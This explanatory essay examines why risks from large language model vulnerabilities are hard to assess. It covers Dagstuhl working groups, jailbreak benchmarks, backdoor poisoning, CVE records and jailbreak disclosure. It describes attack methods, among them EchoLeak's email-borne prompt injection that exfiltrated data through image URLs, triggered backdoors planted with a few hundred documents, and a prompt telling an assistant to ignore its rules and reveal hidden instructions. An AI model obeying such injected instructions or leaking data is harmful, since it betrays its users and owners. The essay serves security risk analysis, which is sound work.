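# Why the risk posed by large language model vulnerabilities is hard to assess

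## The Dagstuhl group's question and what a risk assessment needs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Companies train these models further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, then offer them as chatbots or build them into other products, such as programming tools and assistants that read a user's email. Like all software, LLMs have vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the model or the system around it that someone can use to make it behave against the interests of its owner or user. The risk from a vulnerability depends on both how likely someone is to use it and how much harm would follow, so even a long list of vulnerabilities is not enough to estimate risk.

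In October 2023, Hervé Debar, Sven Dietrich, Pavel Laskov, Emil Lupu and Eirini Ntoutsi took up this problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in Germany that hosts week-long meetings on computer science. They formed one of four working groups at Seminar 23431, which was mainly about defending computer networks. Their text first appeared in the seminar's report, *Network Attack Detection and Defense*, by Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues. A revised version, *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2024.

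The group took OpenAI's ChatGPT as its example. It set aside the use of LLMs to write malware, reasoning that they mostly speed up development, as they do for ordinary programmers. One of its four questions was how complex it is to assess the risks that LLM vulnerabilities pose. The answer, about a page long, lists difficulties that each interfere with part of the procedure security engineers use for ordinary software.

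### Risk assessment for ordinary software

Suppose a hospital keeps patient records on a server. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would have the hospital identify threats, weaknesses, the harm that could follow and how likely that harm is. To do this, the hospital needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they want and what the hospital must protect.

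Likelihood combines two estimates, both for a stated period such as the next year. The first is the chance that someone starts an attack, which for a deliberate attacker depends on intent, capability and choice of target. The second is the chance that an attack, once started, does harm. If the hospital puts the chance of an attempt at 20% and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 50%, it faces a 10% chance of a breach that year. Impact is the size of the resulting harm. NIST counts harm to anyone with a stake in the organisation, so the assessment covers harm to patients as well as to the hospital's budget.

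For ordinary software, a shared system of names and versions makes much of this workable. Suppose version 4.2 of the hospital's records program lets anyone on the network read every record without a password. That flaw can receive an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. The program's *CVE JSON record format* requires the entry to name the affected product and version. The hospital can then check its own version number and install version 4.3, which fixes the flaw.

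Severity has its own standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The flaw in the records program would score 7.5 under version 3.1, in the "High" band, because an attacker can reach it over the network, needs no account or help from a victim, and can read all the data, but can't alter it or shut the program down. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes such scores, states in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The flaw's published base score would be 7.5 whether the server held a million patient files or a handful of test records, and whether or not anyone had ever attacked it.

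Risk assessments of ordinary software are imprecise too, so it would be wrong to expect precision only of those for LLMs. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and that numbers are less rigorous when they rest on unstated subjective judgements. The hospital's 20% was such a judgement, but the hospital knew what it was protecting, where the flaw was and how to remove it.

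### What an attack on a language model looks like

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but explains it when the user asks for a novel scene in which one character teaches another.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so they never need to interact with the model directly. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes a medical case in which an attacker plants a hidden instruction in an outside knowledge base. A clinical assistant that consults the knowledge base then recommends a drug that the patient should not take.

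An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, and it takes effect only when a chosen trigger is present. Debar and colleagues cite an example from previous research where the trigger is the name "Joe Biden". The poisoned model behaves normally until a prompt contains the name. It might then label a text as positive regardless of its content, or produce a string of single characters.

LLM products also contain ordinary bugs, which the group set aside as nothing new. The attacks above are different because they exploit the ability that makes a model useful, which is interpreting whatever people write to it. The group doubted that a model could have this ability without some exposure to manipulation through the same text. There may be no update that removes the exposure without also removing the ability.

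### Five reasons, and what each one breaks

The group's list begins with training data. Developers scrape most of this data from the web, without a clear record of its origin and in quantities far too large to inspect. Attackers can add to the same web pages. The group expected the poisoned share to stay small, which makes it difficult to damage a model broadly but still allows attacks on narrow topics. Poisoning undermines the step in which an assessor finds a flaw and ties it to a product version. An engineer can point to the line in the records program where the password check is missing, but nobody can locate a backdoor that way, and it may have entered with the original web data or during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set), perhaps at another company. The group also listed as an open question whether anyone can patch a poisoned model without retraining it.

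The second reason, opacity, combines two problems with different remedies. One is secrecy. OpenAI declined to publish the architecture, size, training data or training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The other is that these systems are hard to understand even with all the files, and publishing more would not fix that. Both problems make it harder to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries it. For the records program, an engineer can read the code and conclude that the attack works on version 4.2 and fails on version 4.3. For an LLM, the assessor mostly has to try attacks and count successes, and the count covers only the attacks they thought of.

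The impact of a vulnerability is hard to state because large language models have such diverse uses and users. People use the same model for summarising, writing and answering questions, in schools, customer service and hospitals, and the users range from children to professionals. A jailbreak that embarrasses a shop when used on its chatbot could do real damage in a tutor for ten-year-olds. A single figure for the harm a model's vulnerability can do would have to average over all these uses and users. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes to assess each deployment instead of the base model, where a deployment includes the data the model can see, the tools it can use, the authority it has and the people who oversee it. That seems right, because an injected instruction that can mislead the user of a chatbot that only answers questions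 can forward the inbox to a stranger in an assistant with permission to send email.

The group added another reason only in the December 2024 version: developers design LLMs to be task-agnostic. This is similar to the diversity of uses, but it causes problems earlier, when the threat model is written. The makers of a records program know its job and can write down what it must never do, but the developer of a general model does not know which assets the model will be able to reach or who will want them. Customers also often deploy the model off the shelf, without security measures suited to their setting. The group proposed combining audits before release with monitoring and updates afterwards. In its conclusion, it made the more worrying suggestion that a backdoor may in essence be "just yet another task". If so, a tester looking for backdoors in a model built to do anything has no specification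 to check it against.

Speed of change, the last item, affects how long an assessment stays valid. NIST treats the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time", but assessments of large language models go out of date much sooner because data, algorithms, training strategies and uses all change together. For example, a company may connect a chatbot to a search engine or train a model on text that other models wrote. An estimate for the coming year may describe a model that its developer withdraws within months.

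These reasons affect some organizations more than others. A hospital that uses one model for one job, with a fixed set of tools, can identify its assets and users, which the company that trained the model cannot do. The hospital therefore avoids much of the difficulty caused by diversity and generality. Unknown training data and opacity make assessment harder for both, and probably more so for the hospital, which has less information about the model. The group did not rank its reasons or test them by experiment, so the list is best read as an argument, by people who know how assessments work, about where assessments will fail.

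### Who suffers harm, and how much

Debar and colleagues return to impact near the end of their paper, asking which users and applications an attack affects, whether anyone can quantify the damage, and by what criteria. They give particular attention to discrimination. Different groups of people phrase their prompts differently, so an attacker could tie a trigger to a style of grammar, a cultural reference or certain keywords. The model would then mistreat one group while working normally for everyone else, and a measure of average damage would barely reflect the harm.

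The damage from flawed code written by a model is also hard to assess, because it occurs in other people's software, possibly long after the conversation has ended. An assessor who looks only at the model's users will miss most of the victims. The group compares a compromised coding model to the malicious compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, which inserted a backdoor into programs it compiled.

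The group concluded that the wide range of uses for large language models makes predicting the actual impact of attacks "a very difficult, if not impossible task". It wrote less about likelihood, mainly suggesting that an attacker's effort could be measured by the time or the amount of poisoned data an attack needs. The group did not propose a risk metric, a severity scale or a scheme for disclosing flaws.

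### A framework from the 2025 seminar

Laskov and Lupu came back to the subject in November 2025, as two of the four organisers of Seminar 25461, a Dagstuhl meeting wholly about LLMs. Its report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, includes the outline of a threat-modelling framework from a working group of seven, Lupu among them. It has four elements:

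1. a business-impact analysis, which identifies the critical assets and what their compromise would cost;
2. a model of the attack surface, which works back from those harms to concrete vulnerabilities in the system;
3. a description of threat sources, from nation states to insiders and people who cause harm by accident;
4. a light scoring method that combines the likelihood of each scenario with the severity of its impact.

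Starting from impact is a sensible response to the 2024 verdict. The hospital only has to ask what it would lose if someone corrupted its own assistant, rather than predict the harm a model could do across all its uses. But this gives a narrower view. NIST warns that the starting point of an analysis can bias it and leave some risks unidentified, and recommends a second analysis from a different starting point. An analysis that begins with an organisation's critical assets could easily overlook harm to outsiders, which was the concern of several of the 2024 group's questions.

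Günnemann and colleagues describe two ways to judge the total. The weakest-link view takes the risk along the easiest path an attacker could follow. The full attack-surface view adds up the risk across all feasible paths. Suppose the hospital's assistant has three of them: a poisoned knowledge base, a stolen staff login and a malicious plug-in. Each has a 10% chance of success over the year, and the three are independent. On the weakest-link view the figure is 10%. Across the whole surface it is the chance that at least one path succeeds:

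$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^3 = 1 - 0.729 = 0.271$$

or about 27%. The gap depends on the paths being comparable. With one path at 60% and two at 1%, the results are 60% and about 61%, and the choice of view hardly matters. It also depends on independence, which is hard to verify in practice. If all three paths run through the same filter, so that they succeed or fail together, the true figure falls back to 10%; if no two of them could succeed in the same year, it rises to 30%.

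Published assessments of LLM systems tend to take the simpler view. In assessing a hospital assistant much like this one, Nagaraja and Bahsi multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and score every risk by its most plausible path. In a second paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), they again score by the easiest of several alternative routes. Under that rule, closing two of three equally easy routes does not change the score, although in the example above it would cut the overall chance of a breach from 27% to 10%.

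Whichever view an assessor takes, the likelihoods have to come from outside the framework. The 10% in the example is an assumption. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate likelihood largely from how much knowledge and technical skill an attack requires, which reflects how easy the attack is but not whether anyone intends to try it. In the second paper, they take ratings from the CVSS scores of comparable CVE entries, and where no entry matches, they reason by analogy from flaws in conventional software.

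*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines risk more formally, in terms of the probability of successful exploitation and the potential damage, and describes estimating that probability as complex. Estimates could draw on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), data from attack competitions, expert judgement and statistics on known incidents. The paper uses the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that count as successful, for its own calculations. Another group at the 2025 seminar had doubts about existing tests of this kind, but even a perfect one would supply only the 50% in the hospital's original calculation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Estimating the 20%, the chance that anyone makes the attempt, requires evidence about attackers.

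## What controlled attacks and benchmarks can measure

If testers send 1,000 attack prompts to a model and judge that 10 of them drew out a forbidden answer, the attack success rate is 1%. This is the chance that a single prompt succeeds. An attacker who fails once can try again, so the chance that an attack succeeds, which is the figure used in the hospital's calculation, may be higher.

As with the three attack paths into the hospital's assistant, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that every try fails. For $n$ independent tries, each with a chance $p$ of success, that is

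$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this comes to $1 - 0.366$, or about 63%, so most people who try 100 times will succeed at least once, even though each prompt has a 99% chance of failing.

That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose two chatbots both score 1% when testers send each of 100 harmful requests once. The first has a 1% chance of answering each request every time it is sent. The second always answers one particular request and never answers the other 99. After 100 tries at every request, the first chatbot has answered about 63 of them at least once, and the second has still answered only one. Which chatbot is worse depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one specific answer will usually do better against the first, by repeating the request. Someone who would be happy with any of the 100 answers is certain to get one from the second by going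 through the list once, but has only a 63% chance with the first. Because their average scores are the same, testers can only tell the two chatbots apart by repeating the same requests.

Attack success rates also depend on whether an attack is made in a single message or spread over several turns. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares the two for 15 models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% in the longer conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Other models' rates fell, including Amazon's Nova Lite's by about 35 percentage points, so one kind of rate can't be calculated from the other.

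A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. If attacks on a model have a true success rate of 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$ after $n$ tests with no successes. For 300 tests that is 1%, which by the earlier formula could mean a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled, so 300 failed role-play prompts in English provide little evidence about attacks in another language.

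The tests may not be independent either. A working group at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar informally checked existing benchmarks and found that many items succeed or fail together (Günnemann et al.). If 300 prompts were really 30 sets of ten near-duplicates, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

### Three current measurements

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The test set had 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and advanced only the more successful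 ones to later rounds. An attack worked on a request only if three automated judges found that the answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. Attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain counted as universal jailbreaks.

The results from June and July 2026 were very uneven:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
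|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures depend a lot on how they are calculated. The average cost is what the team spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards this is $24, the figure in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those the team found were variations on the same idea. Giving near-duplicates less weight, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first jailbreak at $206. The estimate rose to $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap first round and tests every candidate in full. The order of the four models stayed the same at every setting they tried.

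The $14,000 figure is an estimate, because the search found no jailbreak whose cost could be measured. The team used the rule of three to find the highest success rate compatible with finding nothing, then calculated the average cost of a search at that rate. The resulting lower limit is the same for both strong models in every domain, so it can't be used to rank them. The same limit is given for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search found no universal jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with the launch post, which describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working across every domain.

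OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, uses attacks from those competitions in its own benchmarks. It reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, and its reports from mid-November 2026 give these rates:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
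|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan's own competition data suggest that it would be a mistake to treat repeated attempts as independent. If they were, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% would grow to about 76% over 100 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% to more than 99%. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. If everyone had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, and each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically every participant would have succeeded. Only 1,179, roughly a quarter, did. Presumably many people gave up early while a skilled minority succeeded repeatedly, in which case the average rate describes neither group well.

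The third measurement is the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that a model could get a perfect score on a test of refusals alone by refusing everything. The index therefore also gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, though refusals of harmful requests count for more. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) without any separate safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it means the index compares whole commercial systems with bare open-weight models.

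FAR.AI and Gray Swan agree where their results can be compared. Both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's, though they tested different generations of models. Their results could have differed, because FAR.AI looks for a reusable attack while Gray Swan counts every break. A model that fails occasionally and unpredictably could have no universal jailbreaks but still break in a noticeable share of attempts. The Safety Index could rank models differently from both, even if all three were accurate, because it also deducts points when a model refuses harmless questions.

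### Adaptive attacks and unreliable judges

FAR.AI used only static attacks, which testers prepare in advance and do not adjust in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks would have cost too much to run at this scale, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Weeks earlier, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic had addressed by July.

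Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tuned to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model on its user's task while it reads outside material. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

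Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all. They left the question of how much an attack would need for later work. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas the large developers combine several layers, which does seem to help. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing done with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies reported successful jailbreaks of every frontier model tested, but also said that dedicated engineering had made them significantly harder.

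Large tests also depend on automated judges, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. FAR.AI checked its judges against people on 600 responses, and they agreed on 89% of them. The judges seldom mistook a failed attack for a success (2.3% of failures), but they missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of successes on every attack, one that worked on all of the biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, models may seem more resistant to biology attacks than they are because the judges missed some successes.

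Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between models. They have some evidence of this for the weaker models, since the judges missed similar shares of successful jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The 200 responses they checked from the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, contained no real jailbreaks, so they have no evidence of how often the judges miss successful jailbreaks for those models.

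The Dagstuhl benchmark group also worried that developers can train new models on published test items and have a commercial reason to do so. A better score may then only mean that the model was trained on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason. The Dagstuhl group recommended that benchmarks keep changing their content and run several adaptive attacks. But a strong adaptive attack exploits the particular defence it targets, so two defences never face quite the same test.

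Problems of this kind are common in published research. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 papers on LLMs from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. One of the more common was failing to identify the exact model. A name such as ChatGPT can cover several versions, and the study's own experiments showed that the version affects how well a model resists jailbreaks. Only about half of the papers study the security of LLMs themselves, and the rest use LLMs for tasks such as finding bugs. A pitfall doesn't by itself make a paper's conclusion false, so the study is a better reason to check the details of papers than to conclude that the field's results are wrong.

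Benchmarks can still support comparisons between models when their absolute numbers are unreliable, because if every model faces the same attacks and the same judges, many of the errors will affect all of them in a similar way. FAR.AI's stable ranking is some support for this. Its random and expert-guided attacks on Grok and Gemini also ranked the ten combinations of model and domain in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order). The argument is convincing for a gap as wide as that between $58 and $14,000, but much less so for small gaps or for a model whose developer has prepared for these particular techniques.

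The cost of an attack is also more useful to a risk assessor than its success rate alone, because the assessor can compare the cost with the resources an attacker is likely to have. The Dagstuhl benchmark group encouraged research on measuring attack budgets in money and time, but warned against using such budgets to make tests artificially easy. FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who already has its tools, and the team presents them as relative measures of difficulty for everyone else. The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the prices do not measure capability gain, which is what an attacker could do with the model but not with other tools.

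### Backdoors

These methods work only if the tester has a realistic chance of finding a prompt that succeeds. With a backdoor, that chance can be close to zero. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such sequences, so a million random guesses would almost certainly miss the right one. Three hundred clean tests would show that the model usually behaves well on ordinary prompts, as the attacker intended. Adaptive search may not help much either, because it relies on partial successes, and a backdoor may not produce any until the whole trigger is present.

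It therefore matters how easily someone could plant a backdoor, and researchers have tested this. Debar and colleagues expected attackers to control only a small share of the training data, which would be enough for narrow attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data a narrow attack needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training data.

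The Dagstuhl group was right that poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough, but the share now looks like the wrong thing to measure, because the number of documents needed hardly changed with model size in these experiments. If the share were what mattered, an attacker would need 20 times as many documents for the largest model, and developers could gain some protection just by collecting more data. The result fits the group's own suggestion of measuring an attacker's effort by the amount of poisoned data. The evidence is limited because commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, writing subtly flawed code. The researchers could also measure their success easily because they knew the trigger, which an outside tester would not.

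### Does a bypass always exist?

Testing can't find every attack, and Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that it is also impossible to build safeguards with no gaps. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

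Vassilev treats safeguards as a checker, a program that confirms a statement when it receives a valid proof. The theorem says that for any checker there is a true statement that it will never confirm, whatever proof it receives. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
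2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of those prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt.
3. Such a program can be very short. The only part that grows with $n$ is the number $n$ itself, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For large $n$, the program is shorter than $n$ and outputs $x$, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just confirmed.

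Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any finite set of safeguards, and gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without confirming that statement. For example, the theorem applies to a filter that refuses every prompt, yet nothing gets past that filter. Such a filter would be useless, so a proof that bypasses exist would presumably need a further assumption about how much harmless use the system must allow. The conclusion may well be true of useful systems, and the experimental results of Nasr and colleagues and of Davies suggest that it is.

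Even if one accepts the conclusion, it shows only that a bypass exists. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. It also doesn't estimate how many bypasses exist, what resources a search would take or how often it would succeed. In a summary that NIST published in June 2026, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming and updates until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is a sensible goal, but the theorem doesn't show whether anyone can reach it.

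A related proof concerns the computing time a defender needs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that inspects an AI agent's plans, written as programs, before they run. With a limit on running time, the gatekeeper can in principle check any rule. But to be right every time, it must use nearly all the allowed time on at least some plans, which may be far longer than is practical in a working system.

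## What deployed systems and vulnerability reports show

Laboratory tests estimate how hard a model is to attack. To estimate how likely an attack is, the hospital in the earlier example would also need to know how many people attack such systems and what they do when they succeed. For ordinary software, it could consult two public records, the CVE catalogue of known flaws and a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Both contain entries for LLM products, but they cover the software around the models much better than the models themselves.

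### Which flaws receive a CVE entry

EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, fits the CVE system well. It was an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. The attacker emails the victim instructions worded as if for a human reader, which gets the instructions past Microsoft's filter. Even if the victim never opens the email, Copilot retrieves it when they later ask a related question, follows the instructions and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. The victim's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker.

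Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3. It fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Microsoft could fix it because the attack needed the application as well as the model. A company can restrict where an assistant's answers may send data, even if the model can still be manipulated by planted instructions.

A jailbreak of the model itself is harder to record in this way. The developer of a hosted model can change it without changing its name, so there may be no stable version to list. What counts as one flaw is also unclear. The CVE rules give separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently, but blocking one wording of a jailbreak may or may not block another. The 385 universal jailbreaks from FAR.AI's expert-guided search on Grok 4.5 could reasonably count as 385 flaws or as a handful.

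There is also no agreement that a jailbreak is a flaw. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 25, 2026, forbid organisations from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI. But the rules also advise against treating a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. A classifier that screens requests for harmful content seems to be imperfect detection of this kind. However, the program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that let someone violate a security policy, which a jailbreak arguably does, and the rules favour assigning an identifier when the case remains unclear.

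A product's supplier has a lot of influence over whether a flaw receives a CVE identifier. It usually gets the first opportunity to assign one, although the CVE program can review a refusal once the flaw is public. OpenAI (2025), which assigns identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and directs people to separate channels for AI safety. It also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers. Under that policy, a ChatGPT flaw similar to EchoLeak might never receive an entry, so the number of entries for each company partly reflects its policy on assigning identifiers.

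NVIDIA argues that CVE entries should be assigned to applications and frameworks rather than models. When an attacker extracts training data through carefully chosen questions, for example, it considers the model to be "behaving as expected" and wants the surrounding system to prevent this. A working group on AI holds a similar view, that most issues arise in applications of models, according to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the program. The group has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injections should receive identifiers.

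How an attack is classified can depend on the product. In an entry from November 2026, CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists a flaw in OpsTree REMS, versions up to 1.0.0, that lets a logged-in user tell the program's chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. Someone who did this to a general chatbot would probably call it a jailbreak, but here it received a CVE entry as a flaw in a named program with a version number. CIRCL lists 29 entries under the same class of weakness, prompt injection. That class probably doesn't contain every case, since Microsoft described EchoLeak as a form of command injection.

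### Flaws that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. Entries are listed by vendor and product, so a count of LLM-related flaws depends on which products one includes. Two clear candidates are Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from other programs to many models.

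Radical Notion's tracking page, *langflow-ai langflow Vulnerabilities*, lists six Langflow flaws in the catalogue. The catalogue also includes at least three LiteLLM flaws. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes one that gives attackers access to the gateway's database. *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers one that lets them inject commands, and *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports another from September. Together, these make up at least nine entries, a tiny part of a catalogue that already held 1,401 in August 2025.

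These nine are flaws in programs, and the attacks on them look like ordinary software attacks. Attackers can exploit Langflow, for example, without having to manipulate a model. One of the nine flaws lets an attacker without an account run code on Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). Attackers used an earlier Langflow flaw to take remote control of machines and install cryptocurrency miners, a Qualys researcher says in SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*.

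Attackers could be using jailbreaks every day without those jailbreaks qualifying for CISA's catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Most jailbreaks have no identifier, and many have no clear remedy.

Even for flaws that do qualify, the catalogue records only that someone has exploited them. Radical Notion counts 107 published flaws in Langflow since 2024, so attackers are known to have used about 6% of them. Several speakers at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July said that, across software in general, the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. Knowing which flaws have been exploited helps a company decide what to fix first. But the 6% is a share of flaws, and the hospital wants to know how likely someone is to attack its own server this year.

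### Where jailbreak reports go

Someone who finds a jailbreak usually has to deal with the developer directly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) surveyed the options in August 2026. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and that the terms varied a lot, even within Anthropic.

| Developer | Route for reports | Terms |
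|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Developer must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty for the same weapons | Same; no publication without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement; publication after coordination |
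| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No way to describe the method, no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of action |

Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

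The developers also decide how serious a report is and when to act on it, often by unpublished criteria. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for several of them before release, but the companies still dispute its severity judgements and set their own timetables. The CVE Program, by contrast, requires every organisation that assigns identifiers to offer a reporting route without terms that would prevent publication of an entry. A researcher who reports an ordinary bug in OpenAI's software therefore has a route to a public record, which a researcher who reports a jailbreak does not have.

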